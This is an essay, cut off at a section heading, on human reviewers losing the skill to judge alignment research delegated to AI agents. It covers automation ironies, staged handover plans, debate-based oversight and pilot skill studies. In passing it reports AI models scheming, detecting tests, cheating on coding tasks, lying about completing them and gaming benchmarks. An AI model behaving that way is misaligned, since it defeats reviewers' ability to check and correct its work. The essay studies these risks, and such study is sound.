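# Loss of human skill at judging alignment research as the work is delegated to AI

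## What it takes to judge research, and how automation can weaken it

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably do what people intend, and on checking whether they do. Until recently, people did nearly all of it themselves, from writing the code and running the experiments to arguing over the results. AI systems now do a large part of this work at the leading laboratories, and researchers spend more of their time reading the output and deciding whether to believe it. People who stop doing the work may slowly lose the ability to judge it, and newcomers may never gain that ability.

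Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a new training method makes a language model less likely to deceive its users. She gives the job to an AI agent, a program that can write and run code and act on the results for hours at a time. By the next morning, the agent has produced code, a chart and a two-page write-up showing that the model deceived the user in 30 percent of test conversations before the training and 2 percent afterwards. Nothing in the write-up looks wrong, and she has to decide whether to build on the result.

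She needs to know how experiments like this one usually fail. Some of the test conversations may have slipped into the training data, so that the model has memorised good answers. The grader, often another AI model, may count a refusal to answer as honesty. She also needs to know how large an effect to expect. If earlier methods cut deception by a third, a fall to 2 percent is more likely to come from a bug than from a real improvement. And she has to notice that the write-up mentions no control model, one that received the same amount of training on unrelated text. Without that control, she cannot tell whether the new method made the difference or whether any extra training would have.

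Judging research takes evaluative skill, the ability to tell whether a piece of research is sound, what it shows and what it leaves out. Researchers pick up most of it on the job, by running experiments that fail and by losing a week to a result that turns out to be a coding mistake. The usual research career includes this apprenticeship. At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, employees start with tasks that someone else has specified, later design their own approach to a goal, and decide which problems deserve work only at the most senior levels, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. Researchers also learn from each other's failures, but some of the opportunities to do so are disappearing. Several teams at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that attendance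 fell in 2026 as researchers took their problems to coding agents, and that one team has stopped holding the sessions.

### How much of the work AI now does

Delegation means giving a task to an AI system and receiving a finished result that a person may or may not check. OpenAI calculated that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, the agents' total was below the humans'. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) counted six hours of interactive agent work in August for each hour that employees worked. A Korean summary of their study, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), gives a ratio of 19 to 1 for the research organisation alone. These ratios compare running time and don't measure shares of the research done, because an hour of agent time may produce far more or far less than an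 hour of a researcher's.

People still direct much of the work. Over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully in the six months to July needed at least one human intervention, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. Anthropic says Claude leads about a quarter of its AI research and development, according to Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026).

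Alignment research is already being delegated to AI. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude agents worked on an open safety problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, while people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. Anthropic adds that the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. A reader who saw only the 97 percent figure would have needed some experience with small-scale results to ask whether the result would transfer.

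Outsiders have trouble checking these accounts. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic from the inside in October 2026 and concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Even the people at METR and Anthropic who saw all of it remained significantly uncertain how to interpret it, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

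### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that such an arrangement can undermine itself. She was writing about the people who run industrial plants, with some examples from the cockpit. She begins with the designer, who regards human operators as unreliable and automates as much as possible. People are left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, whether or not people are good at them. These tasks amount to watching the machine and taking over when it goes wrong.

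Taking over an automated plant requires skill at the controls. When experienced operators move a process to a new setting, they make few adjustments and the output moves smoothly to the new level. Beginners overcorrect, and the output swings back and forth around the target. This skill fades without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching an automated plant may control it like a beginner when he takes over. If the readings then look odd, he can't be sure whether the plant is faulty or he misjudged his last adjustment. He also needs more skill than usual, because he takes over only when something has already gone wrong.

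Diagnosing a fault requires knowledge, and this part of the argument is closer to research. An operator who meets a fault for the first time has to reason from an understanding of how the process behaves. People retrieve such knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and they build it only by acting and seeing what follows. Those who are taught it in a classroom, without practice, will probably not understand or remember much of it. The first supervisors of automated plants had once run those plants by hand, and Bainbridge concluded that the new systems were "riding on their skills", which later operators would not have.

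Besides this long-term knowledge, an operator has a picture of what the plant is currently doing. Manual operators used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build this picture. Someone who suddenly has to take over must act without it. An employee quoted by Anthropic describes a similar problem on days when everything breaks: "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

Even a highly motivated person cannot effectively monitor a display that rarely changes for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since they can copy down figures without taking them in. Operators who control a plant by hand do notice abnormal readings, but mainly the ones they check for their own control task. They may be as poor as anyone at noticing the others.

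Bainbridge's most serious irony is that a company installs a machine because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is deciding well. The computer works faster and takes more factors into account than a person can follow, so the operator can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. If human judgement was too weak to make the decisions, there is little reason to think it is strong enough to approve them. Bainbridge called this checking "an impossible task". Better machines do not remove the difficulty, because the most reliable systems give operators the least practice and so may need the largest spending on training.

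Some of this does not carry over to a researcher reading an agent's report. Bainbridge drew on other people's studies of plants and cockpits, where seconds can matter, and she thought that people could be impressive problem solvers without time pressure. A researcher can take an afternoon, rerun the code or ask for a missing control experiment, so the loss of manual control skills matters little. The researcher's need to build knowledge by using it still matters a great deal, as does the difficulty of checking a system that is better than its checker. Checking is less of a problem on crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, than on fuzzy ones, where experts may disagree.

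In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument directly to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their position paper draws its evidence mostly from coding, writing and medicine. They cite a finding that experienced developers who supervise coding agents tend to treat the agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do, and to assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. The researcher with the deception experiment would be doing the same if she read the write-up and skipped the data.

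The same history also supports a less gloomy reading. Lorin Hochstein, a software engineer who writes about failures in complex systems, takes from the automation research of the 1980s the idea that new automation changes the kind of work people do rather than simply reducing it. In *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, Hochstein (2026) applies this idea to the company's own figures. The share of effort its employees put into "meta-work", such as monitoring agents and building tools to see what they are doing, rose from 10 to 22 percent, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*. Doing this every day may make people better at spotting an agent that has gone off course, but it is much less clear whether it also maintains their ability to see that an experiment lacks a control.

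### Four reasons a reviewer misses an error

If the researcher accepts the 2 percent and it later proves to be an artefact of leaked test data, a decline in her skill is one of at least four possible explanations for her mistake.

Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of practice. *Ontological deskilling* summarises the usual account in medicine, which is that doctors who hand tasks to automated systems lose chances for repetition, correction and consolidation. Older forms of automation can also cause deskilling. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a study published in 2018 by the information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila, of accountants who had relied on an automated system for more than a decade. When they had to work without it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

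Never-skilling is failing to acquire a skill because a machine did the work that would have taught it. It is harder to see than deskilling, because the person's output may look fine throughout. Kevin Crowston, an information scientist at Syracuse University, told Lenharo that such people are "basically borrowing skills from the AI". It can also happen to experienced people. A doctor with long general experience can still meet a condition she has hardly ever seen, as *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* points out, and she is a beginner with that condition. An alignment researcher who moves into a new subfield and lets agents run the experiments from the first day is in a similar position. Fewer beginners are also getting into the laboratories at all. The junior share of Anthropic's technical hires fell from 27 to 9 percent, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*.

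Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. It doesn't require a loss of skill, since a person can know how to find the error and still not look. *Deskilling and Automation Bias* (2025), written for teachers of health professionals, divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, where someone acts on a wrong suggestion, and errors of omission, where someone fails to act because the system didn't prompt them. Omission is probably the greater danger for a reviewer of research, because an agent's write-up discusses the controls the agent ran, and nothing prompts a reader who follows it closely to think of one the agent didn't run.

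Reviewers are also sometimes too rushed to check. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (2026) that the median employee also spends 20 percent more time in meetings than a year earlier. Under that load, people start approving work without checking it properly, which looks just like automation bias from outside. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue" among users who face so many permission requests that they stop paying close attention to what they approve.

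A fairly simple test could separate the four. The researcher reviews a series of experiments containing deliberately planted errors, and the testers record her catch rate, the share of those errors that she finds. They then change one condition at a time.

When a reviewer misses leaked data in an AI agent's work, the first test is to give her more time. If she missed it in ten minutes but finds it in a free afternoon, she was rushed. The remedy is to send her fewer results, and training wouldn't help. If extra time makes no difference, the next test is to show her only the code and the raw data, without the agent's conclusions. If she now finds the error, her skill is intact and the agent's verdict was interfering with her judgment. A sensible remedy is to have her write down what she expects before she reads the agent's answer, because people agree with an AI system more readily when they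 see its decision before forming their own.

If she still misses the error when she has plenty of time and no verdict to lean on, she lacks the skill. This tests unaided performance, which is how well a person does a task without the AI. One such test cannot show whether she lost the skill or never had it. To find out, she needs an earlier score from before she began to delegate, or a comparison with colleagues who learned the work by hand. Someone who has lost a skill may recover it through regular practice; Bainbridge suggested that operators take hands-on control for a short period in every shift. Someone who never had it needs to learn it from the beginning, with feedback from a person who can tell good work from bad, and fewer people can give that feedback if the older generation is losing the skill too.

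In practice the four overlap. A reviewer who has been too busy to check anything for a year is also out of practice. Asking reviewers how well they are doing isn't enough to detect a decline. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people detected fewer of an AI system's errors as they relied on it more, but remained just as confident. A laboratory that wants to know in 2028 whether its researchers have become worse reviewers needs to measure the share of errors they catch now, while most of them still remember doing the work themselves.

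The evidence also leaves open whether losing practice at doing the work reduces the ability to judge it, a question that matters more for alignment research than for most trades. The accountants had forgotten how to do certain tasks, but they might still have noticed a false set of books. Similarly, a researcher may forget how to write a training script without much harm, as long as she can still tell a real result from one caused by a leaked test set. Bainbridge's account gives a reason to expect the two abilities to decline together, since in her view people acquire the knowledge they need for diagnosis by acting and seeing what happens. Anthropic lists knowing "which results to trust" among the things that people, for now, do better than its models. People in aviation have had the longest time to find out whether losing practice weakens judgment, but the plan now taking shape for alignment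 research already depends on the answer.

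## The plan to hand alignment research to AI in stages

AI companies want to automate alignment research because they expect to run short of time. If AI speeds up the development of more capable AI while safety work still moves at human speed, safety work will fall behind. In 2023, OpenAI's Superalignment team aimed to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher. That team later collapsed, but the companies have in effect conceded that they will have to hand safety work to AI, according to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* (2026).

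*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) combines several published proposals into a simple model, and is one of the clearest descriptions of how this could go. The four researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, and they doubt that the plan will work. They worry that research could look convincing, contain errors nobody has found, and persuade a developer that a dangerous system is safe. They set aside the possibilities that an AI system sabotages the research or that the research fails and everybody knows it.

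### Agent N and its successor

In the model, AI development is a series of agents, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, each more capable than the last. At every step many copies of the current one, Agent N, work with human researchers on making Agent N+1 safe. Their work ends in an overall safety assessment, a calibrated estimate, drawn from all the evidence, of how likely the next AI system is to be dangerous. The danger here is scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective, so the assessment is an estimate of

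P(Agent N+1 is not scheming | evidence).

An assessor is calibrated if, of the systems she gives a 99 percent chance of being safe, about 99 in 100 are safe. If the estimate is good enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which then helps to assess Agent N+2. People delegate more of the research each time.

Agent 0 has to be trustworthy from the start because it helps gather the evidence about Agent 1, which helps gather the evidence about Agent 2. The hope is that if each agent is only slightly more capable than the one before, the older agent can do the research that the newer one requires. Bowkis and colleagues add in a footnote that if Agent N+1 will also do alignment research, the assessment must also estimate whether anyone will be able to check that research well enough. That depends partly on the human reviewers, so a decline in their skill should lower the estimate.

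Early in the process, agents build test environments, monitor other models for misbehaviour and work to improve scores on metrics that people have chosen. People set the targets and put together the safety assessment. They also make the most important judgements: whether a result would hold outside the experiment, whether a model has really improved or has only learned to score well, whether the tests cover enough situations, and whether the evidence as a whole is sufficient. Anthropic's April 2026 experiment belongs to this stage because people chose the problem and the scoring.

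Later, agents invent the metrics and the lines of research, and write more and more of the safety assessments. These may gradually come to use concepts that people don't recognise. People evaluate the finished research, give high-level direction and decide where the resources go. Bowkis and colleagues compare this role to a funding body reviewing the results of a grant.

A funding body, though, can usually recruit reviewers who are working scientists and keep up their judgement through their own research. In the late stage, hardly any people would still be running experiments. The researcher from the deception example would have to decide whether a measure of honesty that an agent devised last week really measures honesty, whether forty supporting studies share a hidden assumption, and whether a line of research deserves another month of computing. She may not have trained a model herself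 for years, and a younger colleague may never have trained one.

It is also unclear how to tell when to move from one stage to the next. The alignment researchers Transformer asked knew of no benchmark or checklist for deciding that an AI system was ready to do alignment research. Without one, people could end up in the late role without anyone having decided that they should.

### Crisp tasks, fuzzy tasks and missing feedback

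Bowkis and colleagues place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp ones, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, to fuzzy ones, such as working out what a paper's results imply. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to check. Almost anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, though few people could write down the rule they use. Other fuzzy tasks are hard to check because human judgement on them is systematically flawed, so asking more people, or asking the same people twice, doesn't help much.

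Alignment research has many such tasks because researchers can't directly measure what they care about. They can't put a possibly dangerous system in a position to do serious harm and see what it does, so they have to use proxies, such as honesty tests, readings of a model's internal activity, and experiments on "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to misbehave. Then they have to judge how much they can learn about the real system from these proxies.

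Work that looks crisp also involves fuzzy decisions. An agent that attacks a model to uncover bad behaviour must decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the scenario, how to read an ambiguous transcript and what to report. Someone who reads only the report accepts all of these decisions, usually without noticing them.

Combining the evidence is another fuzzy task. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all suggest Agent N+1 is safe and all assume the same theory of how models behave. As an invented example, suppose each paper has a 20 percent chance of being wrong. If the errors were independent, the chance of all ten being wrong would be about one in ten million (0.2^10). If the papers can be wrong only because the shared theory is false, that chance is 20 percent. A reviewer could read every paper carefully, find no mistakes, and still be far too confident.

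Other sciences have recovered from a great deal of bad judgement. In the nineteenth century, physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether. The field gave up the idea after the Michelson-Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905, and being wrong for decades had done little harm. In alignment, an overly optimistic assessment may lead a developer to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

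Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, compares this with training an AI system to make money. A developer can start with a simulated trading account, move to a real one, and finally let the system run a company. Each step gives more direct feedback but carries more financial and legal risk. Even at the last step, an irresponsible company could survive a few failures, whereas no developer can release a misaligned superintelligence, observe the catastrophe and then adjust the training.

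The lack of feedback probably hurts reviewers as much as it hurts the research. If researchers never find out whether their big judgements were right, they can learn only from the small failures of everyday experiments, and running experiments is the first work that people are delegating.

### Why errors in AI research may be harder to spot

Human researchers make plenty of mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect those in AI research to be harder to find, partly because of how developers train the agents. If people reward research that looks right to them, training removes the errors they notice, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.

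Agents may also make mistakes that a human researcher would be unlikely to make, so reviewers don't think to look for them. An agent might save a test for scheming as "scheming_test.py", and the model under test could read the file name and learn that it is being tested. This leak is easy to fix once someone has seen it, but models can also pick up subtler clues about who wrote a text, and a reviewer would not check for those.

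Copies of the same agent share their weights and training data, so they are likely to make the same mistake in many papers. They also produce far more papers, which pressures reviewers to hurry and gives them more hidden connections to track. If agents also define the metrics, a flaw in one metric will affect all the research that uses it. And some solutions for very advanced AI might rest on arguments that no human can follow.

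Some of this is already visible. According to developers' figures cited by Bowkis and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests on impossible coding tasks 45 percent of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 lied about finishing such tasks in 29 percent of samples. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, told Transformer that training discourages models from pointing out problems in their own work, because they would lose reward for it. Most such errors are still fairly easy to catch. The prediction that they will become much harder to catch in fuzzier research rests on argument, and Bowkis and colleagues don't report an experiment that tests it.

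### What loss of skill would add

Bowkis and colleagues argue from the difficulty of the work, so their reasons would apply just as well to a reviewer who had lost no skill. Loss of skill is a separate problem that would make the one they describe worse.

Loss of skill matters most for errors that a practised reviewer would catch and an unpractised one would miss. Practice makes no difference if no human can follow the argument. But someone who has built tests by hand may have learned to ask what the model under test can see, and so might catch the telltale file name. Someone who has used a method knows its usual failures and is more likely to notice that six papers depend on it. If developers train agents on the ratings of weaker reviewers, more kinds of error could also survive the training, and the reviewers would then face the errors they are worst at finding.

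An invented example shows how a laboratory could fail to notice this loss of skill. Early on, its agents produce 200 results, 10 percent of them faulty, and its reviewers catch 80 percent of the faulty ones. Some years later, the agents are better and much faster. They produce 1,000 results, 5 percent of them faulty, but the reviewers now catch only 50 percent of the faulty ones. For simplicity, the example assumes that reviewers never reject a sound result.

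| | Early | Later, catch rate 50% | Later, if catch rate were still 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results | 200 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Faulty results | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| Caught and rejected | 16 | 25 | 40 |
| Faulty but accepted | 4 | 25 | 10 |
| All accepted results | 184 | 975 | 960 |
| Faulty share of accepted results | 2.2% | 2.6% | 1.0% |

If f is the share of results that are faulty and c is the catch rate, the faulty share of the accepted results is f(1 − c) / (1 − fc). It rises only from 2.2 to 2.6 percent, because the improvement in the agents nearly cancels the decline in the reviewers. If the reviewers had stayed as good as before, it would have fallen to 1.0 percent. If the agents had improved slightly more, with only 4 percent of their results faulty, it would have fallen slightly, to 2.0 percent, even though the reviewers now missed half of all errors.

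The laboratory does not know most of the figures in this table. It knows the share of results it rejected, which fell from 8 percent to 2.5 percent. Managers could easily conclude that the agents had become more than three times as reliable, when the rate of faulty results had only halved. To separate the fall in faulty results from the fall in the catch rate, they would need to measure the catch rate, for instance by planting errors.

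The number of missed errors, which rises from 4 to 25, also matters because all the accepted results may feed into one safety assessment. To keep it at 4 with 1,000 results, the reviewers would have to improve enough to catch 92 percent of errors. The example unrealistically treats all errors as equally serious, and nobody has measured a fall in catch rate from 80 to 50 percent among alignment researchers. But it shows how a handover could go badly while appearing to go well. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* (2026), a short post about an earlier paper on the subject, warns of complacency after a handover that seems to work at first.

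### Judging the output or the process

A reviewer who can't tell whether a result is right may still have good reasons to trust whoever produced it. Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) calls relying on such reasons process-focused evaluation, as opposed to output-focused evaluation, which examines the result itself. For example, someone who wants to know whether a string theory textbook is accurate can try to follow the physics, or can look at the authors' reputation and how other physicists reviewed the book.

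Most judgements mix the two. A detective believes Bob's alibi partly because the story is detailed and consistent, and partly because Bob probably couldn't invent a story that good. If Bob were a superintelligence, the same story would be much weaker evidence. In another of Carlsmith's examples, a manager checks an employee's code thoroughly enough to find honest mistakes but not bugs hidden on purpose. The checks are adequate as long as the manager has grounds for thinking the employee hasn't hidden any.

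Researchers normally have such grounds for trusting a colleague, but they may be harder to get for an AI system. Carlsmith suggests two ways to get them. The first is to study how a model's behaviour carries over from tasks researchers can check to tasks they can't. For example, they might train it on easy physics problems, test it on harder ones they can still mark, and use the result to predict its performance on problems they can't mark. The second is to develop tools that reveal what a model is trying to do. A scheming model could distort both kinds of evidence, so researchers also have to rule out scheming.

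As reviewers get weaker, they will presumably rely more on the process. This could work well for a while, but somebody also has to judge the evidence about the process. A study of whether honesty carries over from easy tasks to hard ones is itself alignment research. It can have leaked data or a missing control, and agents will increasingly carry it out. An agent's track record is also only as reliable as the checks behind it. In the invented laboratory, the falling number of rejections would look like a good reason to trust the agents more and check them less, even though rejections fell partly because the reviewers had become worse at judging the work.

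### Whether AI can make up for weaker reviewers

Scalable oversight means using AI to help people judge work they could not judge well alone. If an out-of-practice reviewer with an AI assistant catches as many errors as she once caught alone, the loss of her unaided skill may not matter much.

One technique is to break a hard judgement into easier pieces. For the deception experiment, an AI system could set out every step between the test conversations and the final chart, and the researcher could check each step separately. Another technique is debate. One AI system argues that the fall from 30 to 2 percent is real, another argues that it isn't, and the researcher decides between them. The second debater has a strong incentive to point out the leaked test data. The researcher then only has to recognise the problem, which is probably easier than finding it herself. People may also keep the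 ability to recognise flaws for longer than the ability to find them.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments that tested debate on 507 people. The questions covered ten scientific and technological subjects that few members of the public know well, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life. Each participant chose between a true and a false statement, read or took part in an exchange with AI, and chose again. About half started with a mistaken general belief about the subject. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued opposite sides over three turns of at most 100 words each.

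Debate raised participants' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Carro and colleagues also tried a single AI adviser, which argued for one of the two answers, sometimes the wrong one, while the participant asked it questions. Accuracy did not improve with the adviser, going from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. The debate group started ten points lower, which is a reason to be cautious about the size of its gain, but it also finished higher. A researcher who reads one agent's write-up and asks that agent follow-up questions is in much the same position as the participants who had a single adviser.

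When Carro and colleagues combined the participants' answers after a debate and gave more weight to the confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Letting people discuss the question afterwards did not improve accuracy further. People who were at least 85 percent confident after a debate were right 75 percent of the time, but only about 28 percent of the judgements were that confident.

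Even the best of these methods left people wrong about a third of the time on questions with two possible answers, where guessing would be wrong half the time. The participants were laypeople, and debate might help an out-of-practice researcher more, since she still knows what a control experiment is for. Carro and colleagues did not test that, and they describe the results of earlier debate studies as mixed. In some of those studies, debate helped when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not, but without such an advantage it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

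Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing methods are enough for a safety assessment. Breaking a fuzzy question into smaller ones may leave some that are still fuzzy. For example, a person might still have to judge how much an experiment on a deliberately misbehaving model reveals about Agent N+1. Existing methods also lack a good way to combine the answers when their uncertainties depend on each other, as with the ten papers that share a theory. Geoffrey Irving, who shares these doubts as one of the paper's four authors, helped invent AI debate in 2018.

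The size of the gap in ability between the person and the AI also matters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes earlier experiments that compared oversight methods across four games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap, but every method succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger. The gap also widens when people lose skill. In Carlsmith's extreme example, a large team of average online gig workers would probably fail to evaluate new string theory, even if they split up the work and listened to AI systems debate it. He adds that checking research at the level of top human experts should be much easier than checking superhuman research.

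### The case for going ahead

Carlsmith nevertheless thinks there is "a real shot" at automating alignment research safely. He bases his optimism on the kinds of evidence available in different fields. In some work, a researcher mainly checks whether a number went up. In what he calls normal science, such as biology, people interpret experiments and argue about them, but they keep correcting their views with new data and have a good record. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, people rely almost entirely on thinking and arguing, and their record is much weaker.

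He groups a large part of alignment research with normal science. This part even has an advantage over biology, because researchers can look inside the models and run experiments at computer speed. So he proposes to automate the empirical research first, and then use a great deal of that automated research to improve the methods for judging conceptual work. The immediate aim is an AI system that does alignment research as well as the best human experts, a much smaller goal than an aligned superintelligence.

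This is a reasonable answer to the claim that nobody can check AI research at all. It is less reassuring about the safety assessment, which people keep for themselves in the early stage of the plan and which Carlsmith himself considers at least partly conceptual. Carlsmith also suggests that the research could proceed automatically while people evaluate it and step in only when they see a problem. This is close to the monitoring job that Bainbridge thought people do badly.

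Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, show what AI agents can already do on tasks with clear measures of success. They gave agents ten well-known failures, including deception and sycophancy, and had them invent training methods for small open models. They judged the methods on benchmarks fixed in advance, and kept one benchmark for each failure hidden from the agents. For all ten failures, the agents' top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. Experienced researchers had submitted ideas for seven of the failures, and on all seven the best AI method did better than the best human one. The comparison favoured the agents, since they could try about 150 methods and keep the best, while the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result.

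Chen and colleagues required an agent to describe each method in a short paper before seeing any result, so that it could not invent a justification afterwards. AI monitors then compared the paper with the code. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4 percent of 1,601 runs and excluded those runs. They suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine those methods.

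Under that arrangement a reviewer would not have to inspect every experiment, and the loss of some practical skills might do little harm. But the people who build the benchmarks have to know how a model can score well on a test of honesty without being honest. The agents sometimes cheated by making training data that imitated the benchmark. Someone who has never seen a model do this may not design a test that prevents it.

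There may not be much time to rebuild lost skills. Some researchers and forecasters expect most alignment work to happen within a critical period of 6 to 12 months. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026), a position paper that describes this forecast, disputes the reasoning behind it. The paper argues that progress on automated alignment depends mainly on building institutional capacity, and that more intelligent AI won't remove the structural barriers. That capacity presumably includes a supply of competent reviewers.

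In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, gives the most direct reply to worries about reviewing. He argues that people only need to build a system that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. He says they will be able to read and understand what it does because "it's our domain of expertise after all". He accepts that his team has made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, but suggests that models without good research judgement could try many ideas and filter the findings, or repeat the most interesting experiments many times. Repetition would expose a lucky result, but not a leaked test set if every run used the same one.

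Leike also expects a period in which agents do more and more of the research while people still evaluate the important results and can correct the errors that the agents share. His argument therefore depends on human expertise lasting at least until people have good reason to trust the automated researcher. Yet he says Claude now writes almost all of the research code and does most of the transcript reading (transcripts are records of what models did in tests). In an informal poll in late 2025, alignment managers were willing to give up 10 to 25 percent of their staff to keep their AI tools. If reading hundreds of transcripts is how researchers learned to recognise a model that is gaming a test, the experts Leike relies on are now getting less of that practice, and their new colleagues may never get it.

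## Airline pilots and manual flying

Airline pilots began supervising machines decades before alignment researchers did. On a modern airliner, an autopilot moves the controls and a flight management computer follows a route the crew entered before departure. Another system monitors the instruments and alerts the crew to faults. The pilots watch these systems and have to take over when they fail, which may happen very rarely.

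*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes a 1971 study that trained pilots to fly on instruments, then retested them after four months without flying. They could still handle the aircraft well, but they had become significantly worse at remembering procedures, doing mental arithmetic and picturing where the aircraft was. Airline pilots today, by contrast, spend hundreds of hours a year in the cockpit, and they could keep their minds in practice by checking the computer's work as it goes along. The 2014 study tested whether these pilots had kept their skills.

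### What pilots kept and what they lost

Casner, a psychologist at NASA, and his colleagues recruited 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines, seven captains and nine first officers. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, almost three quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer. They flew in a NASA simulator into Memphis, an airport most of them had never used. A second 747 pilot sat beside each of them and carried out instructions but gave no advice.

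The first set of tests covered hand-eye control. The pilots flew on autopilot, then by hand while following the flight director (a display that shows which way to steer), then by hand with the flight director off as well. Straying more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or 300 feet from an assigned altitude counted as an error. During the arrival, pilots made speed errors on 8 percent of assignments with the autopilot, 23 percent when they steered by the flight director and 15 percent with both systems off. The differences were not statistically significant. They did worst when they had to break off a landing and climb away, missing 12 of 32 speed assignments in one hand-flown condition and 2 of 32 in the other. Casner and colleagues judged these skills rusty but largely intact, although only two of the 16 pilots ever practised with both systems off.

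The pilots did much worse at navigating without the flight management computer, when they had to find their way using radio beacons. All but one could tune the equipment and all but one reached the beacon, so they still remembered how to operate it. But four failed to set the final approach course printed on their chart, three descended below the minimum altitude, seven misjudged where they had to break off the landing, and six did not fly the published heading afterward. Four missed descents that they had just read aloud from the chart. Only one of the 16 made no errors. With everything switched off, pilots have to build a mental picture of the flight and keep updating it, which Casner described to Inside Science as "flat-out intellectual work".

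In the last set of tests, the experimenters secretly disabled the alerts and introduced three instrument faults. Other cockpit instruments still gave correct readings during the first two faults, but every airspeed reading was wrong during the third.

| Pilots out of 16 who | Faulty altimeter | Faulty heading indicator | All airspeeds wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| said something was wrong | 16 | 15 | 16 |
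| cross-checked other instruments | 11 | 10 | 15 |
| diagnosed the problem | 13 | 9 | 15 |
| strayed off course or altitude, or came close to a stall | 12 | 6 | 15 |

The pilots noticed a fault in 47 of 48 cases, but they cross-checked other instruments in only 36 and diagnosed the problem in 37. At least nine pilots identified the faulty altimeter and still strayed from their altitude. When the airspeed readings were false, half the pilots set off the stall warning between 4 and 13 times.

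This result is a reason to doubt that reviewing skill will outlast practice, because cross-checking and diagnosis are closer to a reviewer's job than steering is. The researcher with the deception experiment might well notice that a fall from 30 to 2 percent looks odd, say so, and never open the raw data. She would get full marks on a test that recorded only whether she noticed something, as nearly all the pilots would have.

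The study is weaker evidence of decline than its title suggests. Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group that still navigated by hand. They inferred a loss from the pilots' reports of having once trained thoroughly. Eleven of the pilots still got some practice at steering because they at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off, but none ever practised with the radio beacons alone. Some of the gap between steering and navigation may come from the amount of practice rather than the kind of skill. Pilots who volunteer for a simulator experiment also presumably expect something to go wrong, which makes problems easier to notice.

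An experimenter asked the pilots about every two minutes, except during the instrument failures, whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings when the airspeed indicators failed (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots may keep their thinking skills if they actively follow what the automation is doing. A researcher might similarly predict an agent's next step before reading it, instead of leaving the agent to run overnight. But the correlations could also arise because some pilots are less attentive than others, with or without automation.

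### How fast unused skills fade

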